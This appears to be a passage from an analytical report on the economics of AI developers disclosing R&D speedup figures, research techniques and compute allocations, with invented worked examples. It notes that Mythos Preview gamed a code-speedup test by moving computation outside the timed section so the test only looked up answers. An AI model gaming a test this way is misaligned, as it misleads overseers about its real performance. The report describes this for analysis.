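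Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic intends to keep releasing the measurements in its September post, and OpenAI has said something similar about its own progress. A developer that promises to publish every result gives up the option of hiding the bad ones. In the flat example, that promise lowers the expected price by $3.6 billion if the proprietary cost is $6 billion, but by only $0.1 billion if the cost is $1 billion. Neither company has made a firm commitment, and both could drop an awkward metric later, but their plans also make more sense if they expect the cost to be small.

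Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not publish speedup multipliers, although we would expect them to if publishing did little harm to any developer. They may have poor figures or none at all. Publishing might also harm them more than it harms the developers that do publish, or they may care less about what outsiders conclude from their silence.

Whether a developer publishes also depends on what readers expected. A speedup of 1.7x is good news to someone who expected 1.2x, even though it looks small next to 52x or 12x. Suppose expectations follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.2x and a standard deviation of 0.25x, and each 1.0 of speedup is still worth $10 billion. Verrecchia's equation then implies that a developer at 1.7x will publish if the cost is below about $5.1 billion. If readers instead expected 2x with a standard deviation of 0.5x, the limit would fall to about $3.1 billion. Anthropic's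 1.7x could therefore be consistent with quite a high cost if most readers expected as little as Greenblatt did.

Anthropic may also have had more to gain than usual from good news. When METR's report came out, the company was planning a public share offering later that month, which Chan and Huamani say could be the largest ever. If investors pay twice as much for each 1.0 of speedup, a developer will accept twice the cost of publishing. Publication therefore shows only that Anthropic expected the benefits to outweigh the cost, not how large the cost was.

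According to Brinsa, METR also read a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the August statement's "less than two".

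The exact number mattered because the safety policy's threshold is also 2x. Crossing it would presumably bring extra obligations, or at least a lot of attention, much like the trigger in the models of Wagenhofer and Suijs. A developer at 1.97x therefore has a reason to say only that it is below the threshold. But Anthropic may have believed its estimate was too high, in which case "not yet" was a fair summary. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had probably been crossed, according to thezvi. METR's own 2x figure does not settle this, because the policy refers to the pace of 2018 to 2024 and METR used a later baseline.

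"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true but vague, like "at least six apples" in Grossman's example. Skeptical readers should infer different speedups from it, depending on what they fear. An investor who hopes for a high speedup should assume the lowest one that still counts as significant. A regulator who worries about a high speedup should assume one just under 2x, which would have been close to Anthropic's private estimate.

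Both companies say they publish partly for the public and governments, whereas Verrecchia's model includes only investors as an audience. OpenAI wants to encourage a norm of disclosure and thinks companies should have to track their progress publicly. Anthropic released its index five days after its chief executive called for the industry to slow down, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* places the release amid growing public concern. A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months supports the case for slowing down, while a multiplier below 2x may reassure people there is still time. A developer can have good reasons to publish a figure that would disappoint investors.

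A speedup figure may also be modest because the measurement missed the largest gains. METR (2026) surveyed software developers in its experiments and found that 30% to 50% were holding back some tasks that they were unwilling to do without AI. It concluded that its estimate of the productivity gain was probably too low. Surveys may instead overestimate the gain, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from staff. An AI developer with one measurement that is probably too low and another that is probably too high may not have an overall multiplier it trusts enough to publish, even if publishing would do it no commercial harm.

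## Techniques behind the speedup: what rivals could copy and how fast

A rival that reads a description of a technique learns what to build, which it can't learn from a total such as Anthropic's 1.7x. The developer may have tried fifty other ideas before finding the technique, and the rival can skip them all. Techniques therefore fit the definition of proprietary information more clearly than anything else a developer knows about its own speedup.

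### Estimating the cost from the lost lead

A developer could roughly estimate the cost of publishing a technique by multiplying three quantities:

proprietary cost = months of lead lost × profit per month of lead × chance that rivals would not have found it anyway

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a private technique makes a developer's research 20% faster, and the developer expects to use it for 12 months before something better replaces it. Rivals that read a full description would need 2 months to build it, so publishing takes away 10 months of exclusive use. In those 10 months, the developer would have made as much progress as an otherwise equal rival makes in 12, gaining 2 months of lead. If each month of lead is worth $5 billion in profit, and there is a 60% chance that rivals would not have found the technique on their own, the expected cost of publishing is 2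 × $5 billion × 0.6 = $6 billion.

The formula treats the other 40% of cases as costing nothing, as if rivals would have found the technique immediately. It is more realistic to suppose that they might learn it in any month, through their own experiments or by hiring someone who knows it. If the chance of this is q each month, the expected months of exclusive use lost by publishing are

1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)⁹ = (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰) / q

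Each month of exclusive use adds 0.2 months of lead, so it is worth $1 billion here. The last column of the table uses the flat example again, with multipliers spread evenly from 1x to 3x, and is based on the assumption that a developer can convince investors of its multiplier only by publishing the technique behind it.

| Chance each month that rivals learn the technique | Months of exclusive use lost | Cost of publishing | Share of developers silent |
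|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | $10 billion | everyone |
| 5% | 8.0 | $8.0 billion | 80% |
| 10% | 6.5 | $6.5 billion | 65% |
| 20% | 4.5 | $4.5 billion | 45% |
| 50% | 2.0 | $2.0 billion | 20% |

A developer therefore loses little by publishing a secret that will soon leak. If a researcher is going to take the technique to a rival in three months, the developer loses only three months of exclusive use by publishing it now. This is true whether the rival needs two weeks or two months to build it, because the rival needs that time in either case. However, a paper informs every rival, not just the one that hires the researcher. If the others would not have learned the technique otherwise, the leak reduces the loss from publishing by less than the table indicates.

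### What Google DeepMind revealed about AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is an agent that improves programs by trial and selection. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts to improve, and writes a function that scores any version. The agent picks some of the better versions from a database, shows them to a language model with their scores, and asks for changes. It then runs the new version, scores it, and stores it for later rounds.

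Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) outline this loop in *AlphaEvolve* and report what Google gained from it. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's main language model. This made the multiplication code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the code had taken up about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of the computing resources across Google's data centres, and it sped up FlashAttention, a common component of Transformer models, by 32% in one configuration.

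These savings are in computing rather than researchers' time. On researchers' time, Novikov and colleagues say only that optimizing the training code used to take several months of engineering and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind (2025), in its announcement the same week, said it used to take "weeks". If "days" means three days, the speedup on this task would be 7x if the work used to take three weeks and 30x if it used to take three months.

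Novikov and colleagues published only some of the details. They printed the job-assignment rule, which is only a few lines long, but AlphaEvolve had tailored it to Google's workloads, so it is probably of little use to anyone else. They described the rule that speeds up Gemini's training without printing it, and they abbreviated their example prompts. Google also kept the agent's code private. But Novikov and colleagues did report that when they removed parts of the system one at a time, every removal made the results worse, so rivals can see which parts are worth building.

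Imitations of AlphaEvolve appeared quickly. A developer published *OpenEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, six days after the announcement. In June, the blogger alfredclwong (2025) noted that OpenEvolve had not fully reproduced AlphaEvolve's result on packing circles into a square. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* later beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles using only 150 language-model samples, whereas Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands. By October, *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open-source system, had matched or beaten AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. A later paper on AlphaEvolve, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), lists several open-source systems that followed it.

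The missing details did slow the imitators down. *Gigaevo*, which presents another open-source version, reports that published descriptions leave many implementation details unspecified, which hinders reproduction. Imitators seem to have taken days to copy the basic loop and months to match some of the results. Even these times may overstate the imitators' ability, because the best known solutions to these mathematical problems are public and a rival knows what score to aim for. Beating AlphaEvolve at packing circles also doesn't show that a rival could cut the training time of its own models by 1%.

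Google has kept using the system. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes it as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a task that had previously taken people months. Google has begun to sell access too. It announced a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and extended access to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, 2026). The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

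Selling access is an alternative to both publishing a technique and saying nothing about it, because customers can benefit from the technique without seeing the code. Google presumably judged that it would earn more from customers than it would lose by helping competitors. Exclusive use may not have been worth much, since free imitations were already available.

### What accompanies the 52x figure

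Anthropic revealed even less about the method behind its 52x speedup of code that trains a small model. Claude repeatedly rewrites and times the code, which must still pass the same correctness checks. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives average speedups of about 17x for Claude Opus 4.5, 34x for Claude Opus 4.6 and 52x for Mythos Preview, but omits the code Claude wrote to achieve them.

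Some attempts involved cheating. Mythos Preview moved all the relevant computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the test, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded attempts that failed its validity checks, but outsiders can't repeat those checks without the code.

A rival would gain little even with the code. Anthropic warns that the 52x figure is not a real-world training speedup, and the solutions apply only to the code in the test. The valuable part is Mythos Preview's skill at the task, which a rival can't copy from a score. A rival could run a similar test on its own model to compare the two, but public benchmarks would have told it much the same. The proprietary cost of publishing the figure was therefore probably close to zero.

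Anthropic withheld something more valuable from the same document. Its models had been improving faster than their earlier trend, and it wanted to show that AI assistance was not the main reason. It credits the gains it can identify to advances by human researchers, and confirmed this by interviewing the people involved. It calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are "research-sensitive", though it gave outside reviewers more information. The advances do not necessarily speed up research, but the choice shows how Anthropic weighs methods against results, since it accepted a weaker public argument rather than reveal how it had improved its models.

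### Would rivals have found it anyway?

The chance that rivals will rediscover a technique is the hardest part of the cost to estimate, and AI is probably raising that chance. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution. Anthropic reports that the model found four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to devise, test and implement these four insights.

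The problem was unusually well suited to AI because it was clearly defined and gave fast feedback, and the model still missed the last insight and failed to complete the task. But rivals have strong models too. If an agent can find a technique by trying many variations and measuring the results, several developers may find it within months of each other. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Rivals that scale up similar systems will probably run into similar problems and find some of the same fixes. They are less likely to quickly rediscover an idea as unusual as the Transformer.

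AI also makes published methods faster to copy. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a paper and must reproduce its results. The best systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. This ability helps a rival much more when a developer publishes its code than when it publishes only an outline.

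Publishing a technique costs more if AI helps rivals copy it faster, but less if AI also helps them rediscover it sooner on their own. In the invented example, suppose AI cuts the time needed to build the technique from two months to one and raises the monthly chance that rivals learn it from 10% to 20%. The cost of publishing then falls from $6.5 billion to about $4.6 billion, because faster rediscovery has the larger effect here.

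### How much of a developer's advantage stays private

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how evenly methods are spread across the industry. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how much of the difference in their scores on a broad benchmark came from computing power, progress shared across the field, and the company that built each model.

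In the full sample, which company developed a model explained 14% to 18% of the differences. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less computing power than others for the same performance. Gaps this large would be hard to sustain if every useful method spread immediately. However, Mertens and colleagues estimate one fixed advantage for each company over the whole period, so they cannot distinguish a company that kept one technique secret for two years from one that found a new technique every few months but kept none secret for long. Their "secret sauce" also includes good data and engineering skill, which a rival could not copy from a description.

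The study's results can also be used to roughly convert an efficiency gain into months of lead. Shared progress cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over about 20 months, between early 2023 and late 2024. If progress was steady, efficiency doubled about every seven months. A private technique that doubles a developer's training efficiency therefore puts it about seven months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and a 20% gain puts it less than two months ahead. On a mathematics benchmark, where shared progress was faster, doubling efficiency would put a developer about six months ahead.

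A rival can also make up for a missing technique by spending more on computing power. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. If a private technique halves the computing power a developer needs, a rival can match the result without it by using twice as much. Secrecy is therefore worth more against poorer rivals, unless the developer can use the savings to stay ahead.

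Differences in computing power also make it hard to judge how fast methods spread from the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. If efficiency doubles every seven months, a developer that knows every method its rivals know but has a tenth of their computing power, and never gets more, will take about 23 months to reach their current performance. A short lag wouldn't necessarily show that methods had spread either, because the open-weight developer could have found methods of its own.

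Many model designs are published, so rivals can study and compare them. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, compares the architectures of ten open-weight models released within about three weeks in early 2026. Rivals probably learn more from a newly hired researcher who can answer questions than from a paper, but outsiders can much less easily see what researchers take with them when they change employers.

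### Why some developers publish their methods

Sakana AI released the code for ShinkaEvolve under a licence that lets others use it freely. It says it designed the system to overcome earlier systems' need for many samples and their closed source code. According to the software company Arize, large developers regularly published their methods until around GPT-4 and then mostly stopped, but Microsoft recently published a detailed 109-page report on its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1.

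The formula suggests why a developer might publish its method. A developer that isn't ahead of its rivals has little lead to lose, and a good paper can attract researchers and customers. Publishing can also encourage others to make improvements, which the original developer can then use. These are inferences from the model, and a leading developer might accept a real loss because it values openness.

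DeepSeek is one of the best-known open developers, but it doesn't disclose everything about its models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about their models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all offer open models, averaged 30, compared with about 41 for all 13 companies. IBM, which also offers open models, scored 95.

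Downloading a model's weights lets others run it, adapt it and study its architecture, but the weights don't reveal how the developer chose the training data, which experiments failed, or how its researchers use agents. A developer can therefore give away a finished model while keeping private the techniques that would help a rival build the next one. Wan and colleagues did not specifically score the disclosure of research techniques, so DeepSeek's low score is only indirect evidence that it keeps them private. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may reward transparency more than consumers do.

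### Is knowing that a method works half the secret?

If it is, a developer gives away much of a technique just by announcing its success. In the invented example, the technique is useful for 12 months, and rivals would not otherwise have it in that time. A developer that publishes a full description loses 10 months of exclusive use, because rivals have the technique working after 2 months. If the developer reveals only that some private technique makes its research 20% faster, rivals start looking for it and have a 50% chance of getting it working by month 7, which would take away 5 months of exclusive use. The expected loss is therefore 2.5 months, a quarter of the loss from a full description.

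If the developer also says what kind of technique it is, rivals know where to look. They might then have an 80% chance of getting it working by month 5, for an expected loss of 5.6 months. In this example, disclosing only the size of the gain gives up much less than half of the secret's value, but adding an outline of the technique raises that to more than half.

AlphaEvolve fits this pattern fairly well, since others built working versions from an outline. But it is an imperfect test, because rivals already knew that this kind of search could work. Google DeepMind had published AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, and others had reimplemented it.

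An outline also leaves out much of the skill needed to use a technique. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months learning how to specify their problems so that the system would find valid solutions. A rival with a perfect copy of the code would still have to learn this or hire someone who knew it. But the advantage may shrink as the tools become easier to use, and the study describes an interface designed to help with this.

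Hinting at a technique, like reporting a high speedup multiplier, harms a company most when it surprises rivals. Anthropic's mention of an unpublished advance behind Mythos Preview probably told competitors little, because they must already have assumed that Anthropic had unpublished advances. Anthropic didn't say what kind of method it was or how much it contributed, so competitors had little reason to change what they were searching for.

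## Compute allocation: why shares are published and totals are not

Publishing how much computing power a technique gets can reveal that it works, even if the developer keeps every detail of the technique private. Chan and colleagues rated the distribution of computing power "high" for commercial sensitivity. Yet in September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published part of their distributions as percentages, though neither appears to have given a total.

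### What each layer of the allocation reveals

A developer's total computing power limits how large a model it can train and how many experiments it can run. A rival would mainly use the total to decide whether it can keep up. The rival may order more chips if the developer has twice as many, but may give up on the largest models and specialise if the developer has twenty times as many.

The total for a single model can reveal more, because a rival can compare it with the model's test scores. Suppose a developer says it trained a model with 10²⁷ operations, and a rival needed 2 × 10²⁷ to reach the same scores. The rival learns that the developer's methods are about twice as efficient as its own. At the rate of shared progress that Mertens and colleagues estimated, the rival is about seven months behind.

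Anthropic wants outsiders to be able to relate the inputs of AI development, such as computing power, to its outputs, such as capabilities. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports the company's view that this is easier when people understand how developers produce models. Competitors could make these comparisons as easily as the public.

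A training total can also expose a design choice if the model's size is public. Training a standard Transformer takes roughly 6 operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token (a word or part of a word) of training data. If a model with 200 billion parameters took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a rival can calculate that the developer trained it on

6 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10¹³

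or 50 trillion tokens. Neither the size nor the total reveals this alone. Together they show how the developer balances model size against data, which may have taken it many experiments to settle.

A rival can learn about a developer's commercial position from how it splits computing power between research and customers. A developer that gives customers only 25% could shift more to them in a price war, leaving less for research. One that already gives them 80% has much less left to shift, so a rival might try to win over customers who are tired of waiting for capacity.

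The split of compute among stages of research shows which kinds of work the developer finds productive. If a developer raises the share for internal agents from 5% to 15% in a year, a rival can infer that the agents were worth the extra chips, which is useful to know even without a speedup figure.

The share given to a particular bet is probably the most sensitive layer, because it comes close to publishing the results of private tests. Suppose a rival thinks a new training method has a 20% chance of working. It believes that a developer would give the method a tenth of its computing power 60% of the time if early tests had gone well, and 5% of the time if they had gone badly. On learning that the developer has done so, the rival should raise its estimate to

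(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

That might be enough to make the rival start work on the same method.

### What developers disclosed in 2025

Nine of the 100 points in Wan and colleagues' transparency index are for information about the computing power behind a company's flagship model. Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public documents, using an AI agent to find material they had missed. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

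The compute questions cover how much compute the final training run used, the total including experiments, the length of the run, the hardware and its provider, the energy and water used, and the carbon emitted. They also cover how the company allocated computing power among the teams that built and released the model.

| Company | Compute points out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |
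| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 |

The average was 26%. The only question that more than half of the companies answered was who provided their computing power, and many could simply say they owned it.

Wan and colleagues found the least disclosure about the models that outsiders believe took the most computing power to train. They suggest that companies investing heavily in computing may see it as a competitive advantage and deliberately keep quiet, which fits a proprietary cost. But they also think the very wide range of scores shows that disclosure is largely each company's choice.

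The two companies with full marks may have risked little by publishing this information. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put its model at $7–8 million. Neither sum would deter a well-funded rival, so their scores don't show that OpenAI could publish the same information with as little competitive risk.

IBM and Writer also show how spending can be split among research stages. IBM spent $4 million on processing data, $2 million on searching for good training settings, $2 million on the final pre-training run, and $2 million on later training and experiments. Writer spent about $6 million on computing and $1.5 million on research and development. A newcomer planning a small model could learn from IBM's figures to budget as much for finding good training settings as for the final pre-training run.

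DeepSeek disclosed its hardware, the length of its final run and its internal allocation, but did not get the point for stating how much computing the run used. A rival could estimate the amount of computing from the other answers. For example, a hypothetical run on 2,000 chips for 50 days would take 2.4 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the run would use about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

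Energy figures can also reveal how much computing a developer used. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours, which is about 0.8 to 1.05 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour. By 2025 it no longer disclosed either figure, but anyone who kept the old ones can still use that ratio. If another developer with similar chips publishes only its energy use, a rival can estimate how many operations it used to within about 30%.

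In the 2025 results, IBM and Writer published both shares and totals, DeepSeek published its allocation and most of what a rival would need to estimate the total, and most of the others published neither. These results don't show a general habit of publishing shares without totals. Any evidence for such a habit comes from what OpenAI and Anthropic published a year later.

### What OpenAI's percentages reveal together

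OpenAI published its figures to show how safety restrictions had affected its research. On 7 August 2026, it found preliminary evidence that Astra, its newest class of models, might have critical cyber capabilities, and began requiring higher-security research environments for work on Astra. Over the following week, the allocation of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. The figures cover only the workloads OpenAI analysed, which used reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does.

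OpenAI did not give Astra's share of these workloads, but readers can calculate it. Let A be the GPUs that Astra-class models had before the fall and B the GPUs that other classes had. The increase in B equals 85% of the decrease in A, so

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

and B is about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models therefore had about 25% of the analysed workloads before the restrictions and about 11% a week later. "About 85%" is a rounded figure, but even if the true offset was 80% or 90%, the starting share was between 24% and 27%.

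This is a small example of how two separately published figures can reveal a third. The disclosure probably did OpenAI little harm, because the starting point was unusual and a rival that took 25% as OpenAI's normal commitment to its newest models would be wrong. OpenAI had shut down its training environment on 20 July and restored it with heavy restrictions. Until 6 August, most of the Astra computing in these experiments went to testing safety and security improvements.

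OpenAI wanted to show that when it restricts computing power for one purpose, researchers move it to another, and it didn't need to publish a number of GPUs to do so. An 85% offset shows the same substitution whether Astra's share was 1,000 GPUs or 100,000. A developer can leave out the total without weakening an argument about proportions, even if the total isn't especially secret.

### What Anthropic's safety share leaves out

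Compute allocation is one of three things about AI development that Anthropic wants the public to be able to track. Raj reports that safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research and development. Anthropic's definition of safety work includes alignment research, evaluations, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic considers the estimates conservative, and that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing.

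Both percentages are easy to misread. Ghaffary wrote that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. This wording suggests shares of all Anthropic's computing, including its work for customers, but the figures are shares of research computing. Monitoring is also much narrower than safety work.

The same allocation can produce very different percentages if a developer doesn't have to state what each is a percentage of. The invented developer gives 35% of its computing power to training, 25% to customers and 5% to safety work. Safety therefore gets 5% of all computing power, 6.7% of research computing, which excludes customer use (5/75), or 12.5% if training is also excluded (5/40). A developer that wanted to look careful could publish 12.5% and a critic could reply with 5%, and both figures would be accurate.

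A published share also depends on the unit of measurement. If a developer gives safety researchers its older chips, which are half as fast as the rest, a 6% share of chip-hours would be only about 3% of the operations.

A single week might also be unrepresentative. Suppose a training run uses half of a developer's research computing and safety work uses 6%. The run then finishes, while safety work continues unchanged. If the freed chips stood idle, safety's share of the computing in use would double to 12%. If other research took up 85% of the freed capacity, as happened at OpenAI, safety's share would rise only to about 6.5%. Publishing the same measurement regularly, as Anthropic plans to, would show how much it varies.

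Anthropic's two percentages also reveal something about its use of AI-driven research. Let f be the fraction of research computing that is AI-driven, and s the share of the remaining research computing that goes to safety. If AI-driven research is part of the research total, then

0.06 = 0.12f + s(1 − f)

Since s can't be negative, f can't be more than about half. If s is 4%, f is 25%. This gives a rival an upper limit on the share of Anthropic's research computing that went to AI-driven work in July. A rival deciding how many chips to give its own research agents would probably care more about that share than about the safety share. But the limit is loose, and it depends on what Anthropic counts as AI-driven.

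The safety share should have a low proprietary cost, because a competitor can't build a better model from knowing that 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety. If that cost is near zero, unraveling should apply, and readers should suspect that developers that keep their share private have a lower one.

That inference is weak without a shared definition of safety work. Anthropic recognises this problem, according to Business Today. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power. Their example company gives 64% to capabilities research, 4% to other research, 4% to classifiers that safeguard its models, and most of the rest to customers. If only the other research counts as safety, safety gets about 6% of research computing (4/68). If the company also counts the classifiers as safety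 research, it can report 11% (8/72) with the same allocation.

### Turning a share into an amount

A published share hides the amount only as long as outsiders don't know the total. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI data insight, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The July week falls in that quarter, so an outsider can use the figure to estimate how much computing Anthropic's safety work received.

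Ten billion dollars a quarter is about $760 million a week. But spending was growing at about 4x a year, and the July week came about a month before the middle of the quarter. Spending then should have been about 11% below the quarter's average, or roughly $680 million. If half of this went to research, safety's 6% share was worth

$680 million × 0.5 × 0.06 = about $20 million

in that week.

The weakest part of the calculation is the guess that research took 50% of the spending. If it took 40%, the answer is $16 million, and if it took 70%, the answer is $29 million. Even if all the spending went to research, safety's share would have been worth no more than about $41 million. Any spending on infrastructure that does no computing would lower all these estimates. One outside figure is therefore enough to estimate the value of safety's share roughly and set a ceiling on it, but an outsider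 would need to know how spending was split between research and customers to do much better.

Converting dollars into computing power adds more uncertainty. $680 million a week pays for about 2 million chips running continuously if each costs $2 an hour, but only about 1 million if each costs $4. A rival that buys similar chips will know roughly what Anthropic pays, so it can estimate the computing power more precisely than a journalist can.

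An outsider can also calculate a total from a published share and one leaked figure. Suppose a developer reports that 6% of its research compute goes to safety, and a former member of its safety team mentions that the team used 20,000 chips. The developer's research then used about 333,000 chips (20,000/0.06), or between 308,000 and 364,000 allowing for rounding. If an outside estimate puts the developer's total at 600,000 chips, about 56% of them do research. The published percentage, harmless by itself, has helped reveal both the developer's research total and how it splits its chips between research and customers.

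OpenAI's figures are harder to convert into amounts. Even with an exact count of its GPUs, a rival would not know how many handled the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI analysed. If those workloads took 10% to 40% of the total, Astra's quarter of them could be 2.5% to 10% of the total. A developer can therefore hide an amount better by publishing a share of something outsiders can't measure than by publishing a share of all its computing power.

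A share also doesn't show whether spending rose or fell. At the growth rate Josh You gives, Anthropic could halve safety's share of its spending over a year and still spend twice as much on safety computing. It could also double safety's share from 6% to 12% while spending on other research grew to about 3.7 times its earlier level. The share is useful for judging whether safety work is keeping up, but estimating how many safety experiments Anthropic can run requires the amount.

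### Does it cost anything to publish what rivals already know?

Disclosure has a proprietary cost only if others learn something from it. Publishing compute totals could have such a cost even though large AI developers buy chips from many of the same suppliers, hire each other's staff, and can read Epoch AI's public estimates.

Publishing a total does no harm if rivals already know it as precisely as the developer would state it. Otherwise, the harm depends on whether the extra precision would change a rival's decision. Suppose a rival thinks a developer has between 800,000 and 1.2 million chips, with every number in that range equally likely. The rival will order more chips if it thinks the developer probably has more than 1.1 million. It now puts that chance at 25%, so it doesn't order any. If the developer publishes a total of 1.15 million, the rival will order more, even though that figure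 was within its estimated range. A published total of 1 million wouldn't provoke a reaction.

The developer with 1.15 million chips may not be able to hide by staying silent either. If every developer with fewer than 1.1 million chips publishes its total, the rival can conclude that a silent developer has at least that many.

Precision matters even more when a rival wants to compare methods. If outside estimates of a model's training compute could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a rival can't tell whether the developer doubled its efficiency or used twice as much compute. Publishing the exact total would settle the question. So a developer might safely confirm its quarterly spending, which covers everything from failed experiments to customer requests, and still have good reason to withhold the training compute for a single model.

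The argument that developers publish whatever their rivals already know also fails to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic published shares of compute instead of totals. Outsiders can estimate a company's total from its spending, energy use and data centres, but they can hardly observe how it divides its chips among research projects. If the argument were right, developers would publish totals before internal shares.

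One explanation is that the companies chose shares that were unusually harmless to disclose. Anthropic published the share that goes to safety, and OpenAI published how its allocation changed after a safety restriction. Neither appears to have published a full split among training, experiments and internal agents, or the share given to a promising new method. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to avoid giving others a roadmap, but it can publish its safety share because that figure gives them little guidance.

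Totals may also attract regulatory attention that shares don't. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives a model's computing cost as an example of a threshold that policymakers can use to decide which developers a rule covers. A 6% share doesn't reveal which side of such a threshold a developer is on. Because proprietary costs can include a regulator's response, a developer just above the threshold might lose money by confirming its total even if every competitor already knew it.

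Bommasani and colleagues also argue that transparency can increase competition. An established developer hopes to avoid more competition by staying silent, so publishing a total may help everyone else for the same reason it hurts the developer.

Publishing a total reveals more if the developer expects to keep releasing percentages. If Anthropic published its research computing in chips for one week, readers could convert that week's safety share into a number of chips. If they also knew how fast the total was growing, they could make a fair guess for later weeks. A developer that wants to keep publishing shares therefore has a reason to withhold its total, even if rivals could estimate it fairly well.

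## Lowering the cost through coarser figures, confidential readers and legal duties

A developer that would lose money by publishing an exact figure may still be willing to publish a rougher one, delay publication, or show the exact figure to people who will keep it secret. These options lower the proprietary cost but give the public less than publishing the exact figure right away would. A law can also require disclosure, but the developer then still bears the cost.

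### Ranges instead of exact figures

In the flat example, where each 1.0 of speedup is worth $10 billion and publishing costs $6 billion, developers above 2.2x publish. Suppose a developer can also say just "above 2x", and that this costs only $3 billion because rivals learn less from it. Let t be the multiplier above which a developer prefers to give its exact figure. Investors assume that a developer claiming "above 2x" is halfway between 2 and t, so

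10t − 6 = 10 × (2 + t)/2 − 3

and t = 2.6.

| Multiplier | Exact figures only | "Above 2x" also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.0x | silent, read as 1.6x | silent, read as 1.5x |
| 2.0x to 2.2x | silent, read as 1.6x | "above 2x", read as 2.3x |
| 2.2x to 2.6x | exact figure | "above 2x", read as 2.3x |
| Above 2.6x | exact figure | exact figure |

The share of developers that stay silent falls from 60% to 50%, but the share that publish an exact figure falls from 40% to 20%. The public learns something about more developers, but gets less precise information about some that would otherwise have published exact figures.

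Ranges also reveal more when a developer publishes several of them. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its speedup was below 2x and in September that it was 1.5x or more. If the speedup hardly changed in between, readers could infer that it was between 1.5x and 2x. An outside body could prevent this by fixing the bands in advance, which would also stop developers from choosing the most flattering cutoffs. It would have to place the cutoffs carefully, because a band from 1.5x to 2.5x, for example, would hide whether Anthropic had crossed the 2x threshold in its own safety policy.

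### Delaying publication

Delay works best for techniques. The earlier example was a technique with 12 useful months and a 10% chance each month that rivals learn it even if it isn't published. Publishing it immediately costs $6.5 billion. Publishing it six months later costs much less, because only four useful months remain once rivals have built it, and they may well have learned it on their own by then.

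| Delay | Cost of publishing | Share of developers silent in the flat example |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.5 billion | 65% |
| 3 months | $3.8 billion | 38% |
| 6 months | $1.8 billion | 18% |
| 9 months | $0.4 billion | 4% |

The last column is optimistic, because it assumes that investors reward old news as much as new.

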